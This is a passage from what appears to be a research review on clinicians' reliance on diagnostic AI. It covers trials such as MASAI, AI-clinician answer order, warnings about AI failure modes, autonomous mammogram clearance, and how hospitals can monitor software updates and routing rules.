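Wrong advice from a colleague might have done the same, since people also follow colleagues into error, as when radiologists rely on an earlier, mistaken report. The trial had no group that received the same bad advice from a human, but *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports an experiment with a similar comparison. Second readers reviewed a first opinion from either an AI tool or a radiologist. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion had come from the AI.

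So clinicians don't defer only to AI, and radiologists may even be more sceptical of it than of each other. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8%) than with a human (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold. A program also gives the same kind of wrong advice to everyone who uses it, whereas colleagues have different weaknesses. One advantage for a catalogue of failure modes is that a hospital that finds the program's error once can warn everybody.

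Experts are also prone to reject good advice. According to the essay that Medical Economics summarised in August 2026, people in about three-quarters of studies on the subject distrust algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate, and the effect is strongest in highly trained experts. In the skin lesion experiment, clinicians rejected 45% of the advice that would have corrected them and accepted 44% of the advice that was wrong. Telling clinicians to trust AI more or less in general is therefore a crude remedy, because it would reduce one of these errors and increase the other.

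### Who should answer first

A hospital can also change whether the clinician or the AI answers first. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a trial that gave physicians a language model, found no significant benefit, although the model did far better alone. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same written cases, but with a version of GPT-4 built to compare its diagnoses with the clinician's, list where they differed and criticise both.

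They randomly assigned 70 American clinicians to see the AI's analysis either before or after giving their own.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| AI first, then clinician | 85% |
| Clinician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The difference between the two orders could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. In the other group, scores on those parts rose in 52 cases after the clinician saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12.

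The 75% came from the first answers of clinicians who later saw the AI, not from a separate group, so some of the seven-point rise to 82% may come from having a second chance to think. A second chance can't explain the higher score in the AI-first group.

Other findings favour having the clinician answer first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI's recommendation if they saw it before forming their own view. Deference probably helped in Everett and colleagues' trial, where the AI alone scored 12 points higher than the clinicians. But on the kinds of cases where the AI is known to be weak, deference would lead clinicians to repeat its errors.

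The AI can also defer to the clinician. Everett and colleagues found that when clinicians answered first, the AI's diagnoses overlapped with theirs, and so did its recommended next steps. The next steps matched completely in 52% of sampled cases, compared with 24% when the AI answered first. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) warns that a clinician's poor reasoning can steer a model towards harmful errors. For models that conform readily, the paper recommends getting the AI's list of diagnoses before telling it what the clinician thinks.

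The two concerns require opposite orders only if one party has to see the other's answer. Software could send the AI the patient's details without the clinician's opinion, and withhold the AI's answer until the clinician has recorded their own. This takes the clinician some time, so a hospital might do it only for cases that match an entry in its catalogue of AI failures.

### Faster but no more accurate

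Certified software doesn't necessarily improve accuracy either. The ALLIANCE trial, whose primary report is a 2026 preprint by Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues, tested Prof. Valmed, a language model that companies are allowed to sell for medical use in the European Union. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (September 2026) reported that 82 physicians in Germany and Norway each diagnosed three rheumatic diseases from published case reports. Half could use Prof. Valmed, and half used their normal resources.

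| | With Prof. Valmed | With normal resources |
|---|---|---|
| First-choice diagnosis right | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Right diagnosis among up to three | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

Neither difference in accuracy was statistically significant. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that both groups improved, from 22.2% and 23.3% before they consulted anything. If the study had only compared physicians before and after they used the software, the 11-point gain would have seemed to come from the software, but searching ordinary sources also produced that gain.

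The software's first choice was right only 33.3% of the time on its own, so it could add little to the physicians' accuracy. Only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists, and three rare diseases are too few to show which kinds of case the software handles well. But if the time saving holds in practice, it could justify using the software even without better diagnoses, because physicians could spend the saved time on other patients.

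Among physicians who used the software, average confidence rose from 39% to 57% while accuracy rose from 22% to 33%, so the gap between them widened from 17 points to 24. This is a reason for caution, because a physician who is too sure of a wrong diagnosis is less likely to order the test that would reveal the error.

### Explaining the AI's answer

Evidence is mixed on whether clinicians use AI better when they can see the reasons for its predictions, as Jia and colleagues hoped. In the skin lesion experiment, clinicians did slightly better with explanations, overruling a correct AI in 160 cases, compared with 170 when they saw only its answer.

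How an AI explains its answer may matter more than whether it explains it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared several forms of explanation. According to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, 101 American radiologists each assessed 20 real cases with CT or MRI images. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most, whereas a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. Radiologists can check step-by-step reasoning against the image, but a list may look thorough even if it omits the right diagnosis.

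### Telling users where the AI fails

If a hospital has a catalogue of the AI's failure modes, the obvious use for it is to tell clinicians what is in it. They could then rely on the AI in general and be careful where it is weak. Researchers have tried several versions of this:

| Experiment | What participants learned | Clinicians? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Overall accuracy, plus 50 examples of the AI's output | Yes | No average gain, and harm when the AI was uncertain |
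| Qazi and colleagues' first trial | 20 hours of general AI training | Yes | Wrong advice still lowered scores |
| Qazi and colleagues' second trial | The AI's benchmark accuracy, plus a warning light for each case | Yes | Scores 7.6 points higher across all cases |
| Vicente and Matute | The AI's error rate, or a general warning | Students in the first experiment | Fewer wrong suggestions followed |
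| Stringham and colleagues | Descriptions of questions the AI tends to get wrong | No | Better at predicting AI errors, but no more accurate with its help |

General training isn't enough. The physicians in the first Qazi trial had spent 20 hours on it, and all the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment had to pass a comprehension test. Neither group was told which kinds of case the AI was likely to get wrong.

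In the second trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw a traffic light and a numerical rating for each piece of advice, based on the average judgment of three language models from different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9. This result combines cases with sound and flawed advice, so it doesn't by itself establish that the gain came from the flawed cases. If all three models share ChatGPT's blind spot, the light will also be green for wrong advice, a problem that a catalogue of known failure modes might remedy.

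Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, looked more directly at the AI's wrong suggestions. Their participants sorted images of invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells predominated, with help from an AI that made systematic errors. In the first experiment, with 175 university students, those told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its wrong suggestions than those told that it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements are equivalent. In the third experiment, people who received a warning still made more errors than people who had no AI. The task was easy enough to do unaided, so the AI had little to contribute.

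The closest test of a written catalogue comes from outside medicine. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, asked why an earlier attempt by Mozannar and colleagues had failed. In that attempt, descriptions of an AI's weaknesses had helped people who were classifying images, but not people who were answering exam questions with a language model. The researchers measured whether a description is worth teaching in two ways:

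coverage = AI errors in the group / all AI errors

error ratio = AI errors in the group / correct AI answers in the group

The hip fracture program in the earlier audit made 3 of its 10 errors on deformed hips, a coverage of 30%. It was right on three other deformed hips, so the error ratio was 1. This weakness would be well worth teaching if the figures held up in a larger sample. On health questions, two subjects met the researchers' minimum error ratio of 0.5 for GPT-3.5, an old model. Together they covered 36.7% of its errors, so even perfect use of warnings about both subjects would have missed nearly two-thirds. Software that automatically searched for such groups gave mixed results, so poor descriptions may explain some of the earlier failure.

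When Stringham and colleagues gave people the descriptions, they became better at predicting whether the AI would answer a question correctly, but their accuracy with its help did not rise. The researchers point out that someone can rightly decide not to trust the AI and still be unable to answer the question. Similarly, a warning that the AI misreads deformed hips would not help a doctor who can't read those films either.

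Clinicians also learn an AI's weaknesses by using it. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists said in interviews that they learned a program's typical errors and rechecked those findings more carefully. The interviews didn't measure whether this made them more accurate. Experience can also lower trust in all of a program's outputs. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiographers and students trusted a poor program less after seeing feedback about it. That is reasonable for that program, but trusting it less isn't the same as knowing which outputs to doubt.

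None of these experiments gave clinicians a written description of a failure mode and compared their reliance on the AI for patients the description covered and patients it didn't. Such a trial would be simple to set up with an existing catalogue of failure modes. Half the radiologists would read that a program misses cancers in dense breasts, and all of them would then see correct and incorrect outputs for both dense and non-dense breasts. If the warning was useful, the radiologists who read it would reject more of the incorrect outputs for dense breasts than the others did, without a matching rise in rejections of correct ones.

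A warning could help considerably. Suppose it reduced the share of wrong AI answers that clinicians accept from 44% to 20%, while they still accepted 55% of the right ones. Showing them the AI's answer would be the best arrangement whenever the AI was right in 27% to 64% of disagreements, instead of only 44% to 56%. But if the warning only led clinicians to ignore the AI for women with dense breasts, a rule that hid the AI's output for those women would achieve at least as much, without relying on anyone's memory.

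## Trials and monitoring of services that route cases

The experiments and simulations described so far did not affect any patient's care. To learn whether routing helps patients, a health service has to route real cases and wait to see who turns out to be ill. Sweden's breast screening programme did this in MASAI, the first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening.

### The MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, a trial at four screening sites randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading, and its results cover 105,915 of them (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). In the AI group, the program Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored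 10.

The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 or more, they could also switch on marks around suspicious areas, but they were supposed to do this only at the end of the reading. They were told to recall any woman whose mammogram was in the top 1% of risk, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
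| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists therefore did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate a rate up to 20% higher, so they could conclude that AI-supported screening was not unacceptably worse. They couldn't conclude that it prevents interval cancers, although Science Media Centre Spain's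 *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) credited AI with a 12% reduction.

The gain in sensitivity, the share of known cancers that screening found, also needs careful interpretation. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the double-reading group, so screening found 338 of about 420 known cancers in the first group and 262 of about 355 in the second. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so the double-reading group probably had another 65 or so that had not been found by the end of follow-up. Some of these will appear at a later screening, and some might never have caused any harm.

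Screening found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers were probably not about to cause symptoms. They may still be important, because they included 58 invasive tumours of 2 cm or less. Low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, the kind most likely to be harmless, were equally rare in both groups.

### What the trial can say about routing

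MASAI shows that a service can use an AI score to decide how many radiologists read a mammogram. It doesn't test routing by a catalogue of failure modes, because its routing rule made no specific provision for dense breasts or any other known weakness of the program or the radiologists. It also doesn't test AI working alone, since at least one radiologist read each mammogram.

The trial can't isolate the effect of its routing rule. In the AI group, about 92% of women had one reader instead of two, but the remaining radiologist also had the AI's scores and marks and the instruction about the highest-risk cases. Removing a reader is unlikely to increase detection, so the extra cancers were probably found because of the AI's advice. A third group, in which two radiologists read every mammogram with that advice, would have shown whether routing reduced detection and by how much.

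An earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, fits this explanation. Its radiologists did not see the AI's results while reading, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Hernström and colleagues report that one radiologist plus AI found only 4–5% more cancers there than two radiologists did. They suggest that MASAI's larger gain may come partly from showing radiologists the AI's results as they read, and partly from different software.

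Showing the scores was also meant to exploit the rarity effect, in which radiologists miss a larger share of cancers when cancer is rare. The researchers hoped that radiologists would raise fewer false alarms when they knew a mammogram was low-risk, and miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high-risk. Radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women in the top 1%, despite the instruction.

Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, told Science Media Centre Spain that the results may not apply in other settings. The trial used one AI program and one type of mammography machine in one country, and its radiologists had moderate to high experience.

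### Services in which AI decides some cases alone

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic retinopathy without a person interpreting the result (University of Iowa, *FDA's first clearance of AI for autonomous detection of diabetic retinopathy*, 2018). Jia and colleagues were therefore wrong to write in 2025 that no device had approval for autonomous use.

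According to Retinal Physician, staff upload photographs of the patient's retinas to the program. If the quality is good enough, the program recommends either referral to an eye specialist or, for a negative result, another screening in 12 months. Patients with a negative result therefore don't see a specialist. Jia and colleagues proposed much the same arrangement for normal bowel biopsies, years after regulators had accepted the principle, at least for one disease.

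The case for IDx-DR rests heavily on the many diabetic patients who would otherwise get no eye examination. Dai and Singh (2024), in *Using AI as Gatekeeper or Second Opinion*, note that fewer than 15% of diabetic patients get the recommended yearly eye check. Price makes a similar argument about clinics without specialists.

Dai and Singh also modelled whether AI or a specialist should see a patient first, assuming that whoever answers first influences the final diagnosis. Starting with AI was generally better for low-risk patients, and starting with the specialist was better for high-risk patients, for whom a missed diagnosis is most serious. For some patients in between, not using AI at all was best in the model, because the influence of the first answer outweighed the value of the second. The result depends on how strongly specialists anchor on the first answer, which a hospital would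 have to measure.

Jia and colleagues describe a scheme by Smith and colleagues for chest X-rays, in which AI reports only the images it rates as normal with high confidence. The rest follow the hospital's usual workflow. Jia and colleagues object that the scheme makes no use of the AI on abnormal images, where it might detect something a radiologist would miss.

Some newer products write a draft report instead. The FDA gave "breakthrough" status to Aidoc's program for drafting chest X-ray reports, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). In November it gave the same status to another company's report-drafting software, according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The status is meant to speed up development and review, but it doesn't authorise a company to sell the product.

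Europe has gone further in breast screening. In September 2026, Vara, whose tool Leibig and colleagues had tested in their simulation, announced a European certificate for AI that clears mammograms without a radiologist looking at them. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, called it the first such clearance anywhere. The certificate covers only mammograms from organised screening that the program classifies as clearly normal, and it excludes women with symptoms.

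The certificate makes autonomous use legal but not routine. MedTech Dive reports that the feature is available across Europe, subject to each country's guidelines. Vara wrote that programmes "will not adopt autonomous triage in clinical practice tomorrow" and that some guidelines don't yet permit it.

Constantin points out that the company's headline study tested a different mode, so it doesn't provide a miss rate for mammograms that nobody reads. In a Norwegian simulation, *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, letting AI clear examinations with the five lowest scores would have left radiologists with 54% fewer to read, but would have missed 15 of the 949 cancers they had found. A different program with a different cut-off could do better or worse.

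### What incident reports add

Once a service is running, staff can report failures they notice. Regulators also keep databases of injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. These pool reports from many hospitals, so a problem that each hospital has seen only once may become recognisable.

Reports are particularly useful for identifying failures that would never occur in a validation study on stored images. In MASAI, for example, the program did not analyse 342 mammograms because of a software failure. Radiologists read them in the ordinary way, so the women were not disadvantaged. In a service where AI works alone, a hospital would need to ensure that unanalysed images go to a radiologist instead of sitting in a queue.

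MASAI could also say how common this was, because the researchers knew how many mammograms they had sent to the program. A database of reports usually lacks that total. It also omits every failure that nobody noticed or reported. Suppose it contains 12 reports of cancers that a program wrongly cleared:

| Women screened | Share of misses reported | Actual misses | Misses per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
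| 50,000 | 1 in 10 | 120 | 2.4 |
| 2,000,000 | All | 12 | 0.006 |

The same 12 reports are consistent with both rows, even though the rows differ 400-fold. A rise in reports might likewise mean the program has got worse, more hospitals have bought it, or a news story has made staff more alert.

Under-reporting is likely to be worst where AI decides alone. If a radiologist overrules a wrong output, the radiologist knows about the error. But if the program alone clears a woman with cancer, the mistake may surface a year later, when she finds a lump and goes to another hospital. For the error to be reported, somebody would then have to retrieve the old mammogram and discover that no radiologist had read it.

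### Whether a recorded failure has changed a rule

A reported failure can affect routing only if someone changes the routing rule. The MASAI researchers kept their procedures the same throughout, as a trial normally must. The audit of the hip fracture program produced recommendations about deformed hips before any hospital had used the program on patients.

Pixel Magazine's *IA alemã recebe primeira aprovação CE para dispensar radiologista* (2026) describes how Vara's monitoring system tracks mammography equipment, daily performance, cancer detection and recalls at each site. If a measure leaves its permitted range, the whole site goes back to full human reading. This is a sensible precaution that doesn't require anyone to know the cause. But it responds to a site's overall figures, so it could leave a weakness in one small group uncorrected for years.

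In MASAI, AI-supported screening found fewer invasive lobular cancers than double reading (31 against 40), although it found more invasive cancers overall. This may belong in the catalogue of failure modes. Lobular cancers can be hard to see on a mammogram. Hernström and colleagues cite a Spanish study with a similar pattern, but also a retrospective study that didn't support the idea that these cancers tend to receive low scores.

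The difference could easily be due to chance, particularly since the researchers compared many types of cancer. Even if it is real, a routing rule would need some feature visible on the mammogram, because only a biopsy shows that a tumour is lobular.

### New versions, scanners and patients

A catalogue of failure modes describes a particular version of the software. To test the effect of an update, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran Transpara versions 1.7 and 2.1 on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. MASAI used version 1.7, and version 2.1 became available in December 2024.

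| Score with version 1.7, then 2.1 | Cancers found at screening | Interval cancers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 with both | 631 | 66 |
| Below 10, then 10 | 58 | 23 |
| 10, then below 10 | 11 | 24 |
| Below 10 with both | 37 | 87 |
| All | 737 | 200 |

Under MASAI's rule, the update would have added a second radiologist for 58 of the women whose cancers were found at screening and removed one for 11, a clear improvement overall. However, for three of those 11 cancers, both radiologists had rated the mammogram as at least moderately suspicious, so the new version gave lower scores to some tumours that were not especially subtle.

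The interval cancers show why a hospital can't rely on totals. Version 1.7 gave 90 of the 200 cancers a score of 10 and version 2.1 gave 89 that score, but 47 of the women would have moved from one pathway to the other. A catalogue entry based on the 110 cancers that the old version scored below 10 would be out of date for 23 of them and would omit 24 that only the new version scored below 10.

The newer version also gave a score of 10 to 963 of the women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily, compared with 774 for the older version. Radiologists who had learned how much weight to give a 10 from the older version would have to relearn it for the newer one.

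Even without an update, the same rule can produce different results in a new place. The developer calibrated Transpara to give each score to about a tenth of examinations. Version 1.7 scored 10.1% of examinations as 10 in Norway, but only 7.2% in MASAI. The Norwegian women were 50 to 69, whereas MASAI included women from the age of 40, and the two programmes used different manufacturers' machines. The figures can't show which difference mattered. But a hospital that copied MASAI's rule might need two readers for a noticeably larger share of mammograms than the Swedish sites did, and couldn't assume that the program's errors would affect the same kinds of women.

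### Clinicians who change in response

The catalogue of clinicians' failure modes can go out of date too. In Goldsmith-Pinkham's study, radiologists rejected fewer and fewer of an AI tool's findings over two years. MASAI may show a more welcome change, with the benefit of AI growing during the trial. Among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* Combined with the final totals, these figures imply rates of roughly 7 with AI and 4.5 without among the remaining women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have become used to reading with AI and trusted it more as they learned which recalled women had cancer. A difference of this size between early and late participants could also be due to chance.

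The same radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read. This kept the better radiologists from ending up in one group. But the trial wasn't designed to detect whether working with AI weakened the radiologists' unaided reading. If it did, the double-reading group's results would have been worse, and the AI group would have looked better by comparison.

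Clinicians normally learn on simple cases before they move on to hard ones, and Jia and colleagues worry that an AI tool that handles the simple ones may leave too few to learn from. They offer no measurements. A hospital could measure the effect by having radiologists read a set of stored mammograms unaided before the AI arrives and a similar set a year later. It would need a comparison group who had not used AI, since otherwise a slightly harder second set would look like a loss of skill.

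Routing also changes what clinicians see. If version 2.1 had cleared every Norwegian mammogram that scored 1 to 7, it would have removed 68% of examinations from radiologists' workload, along with 10 of the 737 cancers found at screening. The share of radiologists' examinations with such a cancer would have risen from 0.6% to 2.0%. Karla Evans and colleagues' experiment suggests that radiologists would miss a smaller share of cancers when cancers are more common. But the remaining mammograms would be harder to read, so the hospital would have to measure radiologists' error rates again.

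Clinicians would save less time than those percentages suggest. Jia and colleagues warn that the cases AI takes over are probably the quickest ones. If each of 680 cleared mammograms would have taken a radiologist half a minute, and each of the other 320 takes two minutes, the AI removes 68% of the mammograms but only 35% of the reading time (340 of 980 minutes).

MASAI's 44% reduction is in the number of readings, so it has the same limitation. Although readings fell, radiologists held slightly more consensus meetings about difficult cases in the AI group (2,023) than in the other group (1,958).

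### Keeping both lists current

Once routing begins, a hospital stops collecting the evidence that justified it. If AI alone handles a group of patients, nobody learns how a clinician would have done with them, and the reverse is true of patients who see only a clinician. Mou and colleagues met the same difficulty with tired radiologists and suggested deferring an occasional case to them as a check. A hospital could extend that idea to all three pathways:

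1. Run the AI in the background on cases that go to a clinician alone, and store its answer where the clinician can't see it.
2. Send a random share of the AI's cases to a clinician as well, mixed into the ordinary worklist and without the AI's answer.
3. Where clinicians see the AI's output, have them record their own answer first in a random share of cases.
4. Link every case to later diagnoses, for instance through a cancer registry.
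5. Before each software release, run the new version on stored cases whose outcomes are known.

The first step takes no clinician time. The second gives clinicians a few extra readings and a few more normal cases. Software should choose the sample, because staff would tend to pick cases that already looked doubtful.

A hospital can check more of the cases that match a catalogue entry, provided it allows for this when it adds up the errors. Suppose AI alone clears 10,000 mammograms, of which 1,000 show dense breasts:

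| | Cleared by AI | Also read by a radiologist | Errors found | Estimated errors in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense breasts | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 4 | 4 / 0.20 = 20 |
| Other | 9,000 | 180 (2%) | 1 | 1 / 0.02 = 50 |

The estimate for all 10,000 readings is 70 errors. Applying the sample's rate of 5 errors in 380 readings to the whole caseload would give 132, because dense breasts are heavily overrepresented in the sample. The estimate of 50 errors in non-dense breasts is very uncertain, since one error in 180 readings is compatible with anything from one or two errors in that group to about 275. Errors are still probably more common in dense breasts, which is what the hospital needs to establish for the entry.

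Random checks are much less useful for rare misses. In the Norwegian example, the AI would have cleared about 80,500 examinations, among which radiologists had found 10 cancers. A radiologist who re-read a random 2% of those examinations would see, on average, 0.2 of the cancers. The hospital needs the registry to find the rest, and it should review the original mammogram of every woman the AI cleared who was later diagnosed with cancer. It should mix these mammograms with others from healthy women so that knowing the outcome doesn't influence the reviewers.

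However, registries are slow, so a hospital may already have replaced a version by the time it knows how often that version misses cancer. MASAI's interval-cancer results appeared in January 2026, more than three years after the last woman joined the trial and more than a year after version 2.1 came onto the market.

The distribution of scores gives a much earlier warning. If a site screens 1,000 women a month and the share scoring 10 fell from 10.1% to 7.2% (the figures from Norway and MASAI), it would see about 72 such scores a month instead of 101, well outside normal variation. If cancer detection fell by a third, from six a month to four, six months of data would show 24 cancers instead of 36, only just outside the range usually expected by chance. A change in scores can't show whether the program is making more errors or which patients are affected, but the hospital can use it to decide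 when to investigate.

Before an update, the hospital should compare the old and new versions case by case, as Larsen and colleagues did, and count changes in both directions. The comparison should include every stored case behind an existing entry. The hospital also has to keep the old images and outcomes, along with some cases the developer has never seen, because the new version may have been trained on any cases the hospital has shared.

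The checks will produce data on individual clinicians as well as on the AI. Jia and colleagues caution that studying how clinicians' skills develop should not become unconstructive criticism of individuals. Reporting results by type of case would avoid much of this criticism, and for most entries a routing rule needs only those results.

Hospitals will have to remove some entries from the catalogue of failure modes. If an update fixes the AI's weakness in reading dense breasts, a rule that still sends those mammograms to a radiologist takes up the radiologist's time and may give the women a less accurate reading. The hospital will discover that the AI has improved only if it has kept running the AI in the background on the cases it sends to radiologists.
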